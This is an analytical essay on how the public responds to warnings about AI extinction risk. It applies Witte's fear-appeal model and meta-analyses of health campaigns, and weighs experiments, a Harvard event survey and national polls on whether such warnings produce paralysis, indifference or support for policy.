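People who hear a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there and the message has no effect. If it frightens them, they then judge *response efficacy*, whether the recommended step works, and *self-efficacy*, whether they are able to take it. Someone worried about skin cancer might believe both that sunscreen prevents it and that they can remember to put it on.

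Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains that people who feel more capable than threatened try to control the danger, for example by buying sunscreen. People who feel more threatened than capable try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger, or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. The perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and their perceived efficacy determines which of the two reactions they have.

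The model also predicts a sudden change at what Witte calls the critical point. As warnings get steadily worse, a person who feels moderately able to cope takes more precautions at first, but gives up once the threat seems greater than anything they could do about it. People with high efficacy never reach this point, and people with very low efficacy start beyond it. A forecaster who switches from warning about job losses to warning about extinction, without giving people anything more to do, might therefore lead them to avoid the problem instead of acting on it.

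| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted reaction | Witte's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low or high | None | Radon gas in homes |
| High | High | People control the danger | Accidents in construction work |
| High | Low | People control their fear | Accidents at nuclear reactors |

People may ignore a warning even when it comes with an easy step to take. In 1988 US officials advised about 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

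Nuclear accidents are a closer match for AI. Witte draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people especially dread risks that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. They also see risks as less well understood when the harm is new, delayed or impossible to observe. Superintelligence would score highly on all of these, so Witte's model would group it with reactor accidents and nuclear fallout, which she expects to make people feel very threatened and not very capable.

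She suggests that people living beside a reactor might deny the danger, ignore it or join angry protests, and she counts all three as ways of controlling fear. Protests about AI are harder to classify this way. MIRI and PauseAI ask people to put pressure on politicians, so someone who protests outside an AI company may be trying to control the danger in the way these groups recommend, rather than to control fear.

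Her account of the Chernobyl accident is more helpful. Several European governments responded by reassuring people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, Chinon and Civaux, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. About as many wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened (40%) as wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation (43%). AI forecasters have written a great deal about the probability of disaster and how to prevent it, but very little about what would protect the public if it happened.

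However, a warning that leaves out a personal step need not make people feel helpless. Witte expects them to fall back on past experience and existing beliefs, so someone who remembers the shortages of 2020 might decide to fill a cupboard. *The internet's latest obsession* (Walker, 2026), an Axios article from November 2026, described viral posts telling people to stock up on food, water and generators amid fears of war, AI and financial collapse. Michael Mills, who has studied prepping at the University of Kent for more than a decade, told Walker that such fears are usually "an overall reaction to uncertainty" rather than about one particular disaster. The article doesn't estimate how many people bought anything, so it gives an example of the reaction but doesn't show that it is common.

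A full cupboard controls the danger in a long power cut, but against extinction it could control only the fear.

### What experiments on fear appeals found

According to ORAU's plain-language summary, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce a risk. The largest test of that claim is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured how far their attitudes, intentions or behaviour matched the message's recommendation.

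Tannenbaum and her co-authors measured the difference as

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{fear}}-\bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

where the two averages are those of the groups and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. The average effect was 0.29. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a typical person who received the frightening message complied more than about 61% of the comparison group. This is a modest effect, but a useful one for a campaign that reaches millions.

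| Type of message | Average effect of the fear appeal ($d$) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.29 | 248 |
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommending a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommending repeated acts, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |

Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can carry it out. Appeals without one still had a positive effect on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.29. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired. The evidence therefore suggests that leaving out an efficacy statement makes a warning less persuasive but not counterproductive.

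The experiments also suggest that making a warning as frightening as possible adds little. In the 21 samples where researchers had used at least three levels of fear, high fear was neither more nor less effective than moderate fear. This test therefore shows no sign of people giving up when fear passes a critical point, though it didn't include a separate analysis of people with low efficacy.

These averages can hide defensive reactions. Tannenbaum's team measured how far people complied but not whether they avoided the subject or refused to believe the warning, and only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. Other research has found that defensive reactions are strongest when a very frightening message gives people little reason to think they can protect themselves. A warning might therefore persuade more people than it puts off and still make some people refuse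 to think about the danger.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, examined the two parts of efficacy separately. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they stated that the recommended step works (response efficacy), and 0.18 when they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they could take the step (self-efficacy) made almost no difference (0.29 with the reassurance, 0.31 without). This contradicts Witte's model, in which people need both beliefs. But only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy, so the evidence against reassurance is weaker than one would expect from the number of participants.

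Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at experiments that gave everyone a frightening message but varied the information about efficacy. The effect was 0.79, which is large. It comes from only 19 comparisons, most of which changed both parts of efficacy at once, but it is the most direct evidence that a frightening message works much better with a believable remedy.

Some experiments went further and cast doubt on the remedy, much as Coxon did when he told CBS that prepping won't help. In one by Smerecnik and Ruiter, some people read that condoms prevent HIV infection, and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. The fear appeal raised intentions to follow the advice by 0.76 in the first group and lowered them by 0.19 in the second, but each figure comes from only 30 people. Across all 17 comparisons in which the message disparaged its own remedy, the average effect was still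 positive, at 0.23, so doubt about a remedy seems to weaken a warning more often than it reverses its effect.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a dispute over whether fear appeals work, which dates back to the 1960s and still divides public bodies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Kok and colleagues concluded in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, and that campaigners should not use them on people who feel unable to act, which probably describes most people who hear about superintelligence.

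### From health to a threat no individual can avert

The first difficulty in applying these results to AI is that even the messages without efficacy statements recommended an action. They told people to stop smoking or see a dentist but did not say that this would help. The figure of 0.21 therefore does not measure the effect of a warning with no recommended step. Researchers have rarely studied such warnings, perhaps partly because there is no recommended behaviour to measure.

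Health advice also protects the person who follows it. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55. Those about the environment or society, where one person's effort often makes little difference, had an average effect of 0.06, based on 11 comparisons and 2,228 people. Tannenbaum's figure for the same category was 0.24. It is hard to know which figure is more accurate, but the lower one is a reason not to assume that messages that persuade people to use sunscreen would also persuade them to support a treaty.

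A small 1965 experiment by Powell, which Tannenbaum's team included, points the same way. It directed threats at the listener, his family or the nation, with 24 to 28 men in each comparison. The effect on attitudes was −0.52 for threats to the listener, 0.84 for threats to his family and 0.01 for threats to the nation. The samples are far too small to be conclusive. Still, forecasters usually describe AI as a threat to humanity, which is even more remote from the listener than the nation is.

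It is also harder to promise honestly that a political action will work. A dentist can tell patients that flossing works. A forecaster who believes in a treaty can say that the treaty would work, but not that one person's phone call will bring it about. In the earlier invented example, the call lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and no truthful wording will make that sound reassuring. It is easier to make an honest promise about a household kit. Buying one is also a single act, and fear appeals work best for single acts. If the health findings carry over, it should be easier to persuade people to store water than to campaign for years.

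Finally, many people doubt that AI could kill them, whereas few smokers doubt that lung cancer exists. In Witte's model, people who doubt a threat never go on to judge whether they can protect themselves. They would ignore a warning about AI for the same reason that homeowners ignored radon, even if the warning came with advice about what to do.

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, applied Witte's ideas to AI, although they noted that tests of her model had found "no clear proof" of it. They asked 891 people in Germany about AI that assesses loans, job applicants or medical patients. Respondents felt more threatened by an AI that decided a patient's treatment on its own than by one that recommended treatment, and people who perceived more threat also felt more fear. This supports the first half of the model, but being refused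 a loan is a much smaller threat than extinction, and the applicant can still apply to another bank.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested whether stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in the United States and Britain. They had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Hoes quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

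*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, reports that among participants shown different portrayals of AI's risks, those who saw extinction narratives became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. They remained more worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about what Hoes called "sci-fi doom". Her wording suggests that she did not want to flatter the forecasters, which makes the result a little more convincing.

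This is good evidence against Lennard's complaint that doom talk distracts from existing harms, at least as a claim about individuals. It also weakens the part of the case against household advice that assumes people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Institutions may behave differently, since regulators have limited staff and funders have limited money. According to the review, the experiments leave this question open.

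Extinction stories raised average concern about catastrophe. If they had mainly led people to shut the subject out in denial, concern should have fallen or stayed the same. The experiments can't show how long the increase lasted or whether anyone acted on it.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the story involves them. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

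Their advice conflicts with Soares's refusal to lead with lesser risks. Their point that people don't see themselves in the story seems stronger than their point about death. Tannenbaum's team found no reliable difference in effectiveness between fear appeals that mentioned death and those that didn't. But someone who hears that AI threatens office jobs can immediately think of their own job, and perhaps of something to do about it.

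Warnings about jobs may work better than warnings about other dangers because job loss is closer, because it is easier to believe, or because people can prepare by saving money and learning new skills. Comparing one danger with another doesn't separate these reasons. Separating them would require giving everyone the same warning about AI but different advice. Some people would be advised to store supplies or call a legislator, for example, and others would get no advice.

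### The Harvard audience

In March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he and the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed the audience before and after. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

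*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are not forecasts of what will happen if governments intervene. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54 of 89) didn't change their answer.

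The people who knew least about the subject beforehand moved the most. (The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all about it.)

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
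| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. The rise among newcomers is harder to dismiss because none of them lowered their estimate, which someone minimising the threat might have done. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers.

Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to rise because it was already so high.

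These results show that people who choose to hear the case for extinction can find it persuasive on the night, but they are much weaker evidence about everyone else. Witte's model predicts that some people will deal with fear by avoiding the subject, and those people probably stayed away from a talk on a book with that title. Half of those who did come are missing from the analysis. There was no comparison group, people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker helped to write the paper. The survey did not measure whether people felt able to do anything about the danger, and there was no follow-up to see whether they did.

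### Polls and public attention

National polls avoid self-selected audiences, but some still measure agreement that requires nothing of the respondent. In July 2023 YouGov put the same statement about a global priority to 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed. In 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. The gap between those students and the audience at Soares's talk is probably due largely to who chose to attend the talk, although AI had also advanced considerably in the meantime.

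Respondents can agree that something should be a global priority without committing to higher prices, a slower chatbot or an afternoon of phone calls. The 70% figure is therefore good evidence that most voters didn't dismiss the danger, but weak evidence of how much they would give up to reduce it.

Other surveys suggest that extinction was not what worried people most. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which Americans generally expected more benefit than harm from AI. Many supported regulation, but they tended to worry about concrete problems such as losing their jobs. For their own study, Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, but thought the developments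 less likely to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public also gave a lower chance of a serious AI-caused event than either experts or superforecasters. Many people may therefore dislike where AI is heading without thinking it will go as far as forecasters expect.

The British writer M. F. Robbins (2026) thinks most people are not interested. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, published on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's post, he described friends who had begun to believe that an apocalypse was coming. He looked for the same feeling among the wider public and didn't find it. He writes that people express worry when surveys ask about the dangers of AI, but that AI had not featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, which asks Britons what concerns them without suggesting answers. He also cites official figures showing that 64.4% of adults felt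 hopeful about their future. He thinks that fear of the apocalypse is mostly an elite concern, and that it was in Viking-age England too.

Robbins was arguing against a bill to ban superintelligence, so he had a reason to stress public indifference. But his evidence is compatible with the 70% figure, because a person can support a ban when asked about it and still name immigration or the cost of living when asked what matters most. Wiblin reads public opinion in much the same way, though he hopes to change it. Robbins wrote too soon after Coxon's post for surveys to have measured much of its effect, and the American poll is more than three years old, so neither source shows whether the warnings of September 2026 changed anyone's mind.

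Alex Wennerberg blames the forecasters' manner for some of the public's indifference. In November, in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), he compared Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk to "a fun little factoid" and complained that the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had buried a 20% chance of disaster within a year under dry qualifications. Wennerberg accepts that such people are sincere, but thinks most people with their beliefs would be frantic. He finds Stop AI's protesters more relatable, since some have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates and nobody doubts their sincerity.

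In Witte's terms, a calm voice might lower the perceived threat so far that listeners never ask what they could do. However, Wennerberg offers only an impression, and the experiments on fear appeals suggest limits to what a more frightened tone could achieve. A forecaster who sounded frantic might also be easier to dismiss.

### Paralysis, indifference or support

Of the three reactions, support for policy has the best evidence. Most American voters agreed with the 2023 statement, the Harvard audience agreed more strongly after an hour of bad news, and extinction stories increased concern in experiments with more than 10,000 people. This evidence shows that people will endorse a collective remedy when asked, but not that they will vote, pay or campaign for one.

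The evidence for indifference is weaker, but indifference would fit the low priority people seem to give AI when nobody brings it up. A detailed theory predicts paralysis, but little direct evidence supports it. Fear appeals without efficacy statements were less effective than those with them, but they still moved people in the intended direction.

Paralysis is hard to tell from indifference, so it shouldn't be ruled out. Someone who doesn't mention AI to a pollster may think the danger is nonsense, or may be very worried and prefer not to discuss it. To tell the two apart, pollsters would have to ask how threatened people feel and whether they think anything they could do would help. The answers would affect what forecasters should say next. Advice about water and telephone calls might help someone who is worried, but someone who thinks the danger is nonsense would first need a reason to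 believe the warning.
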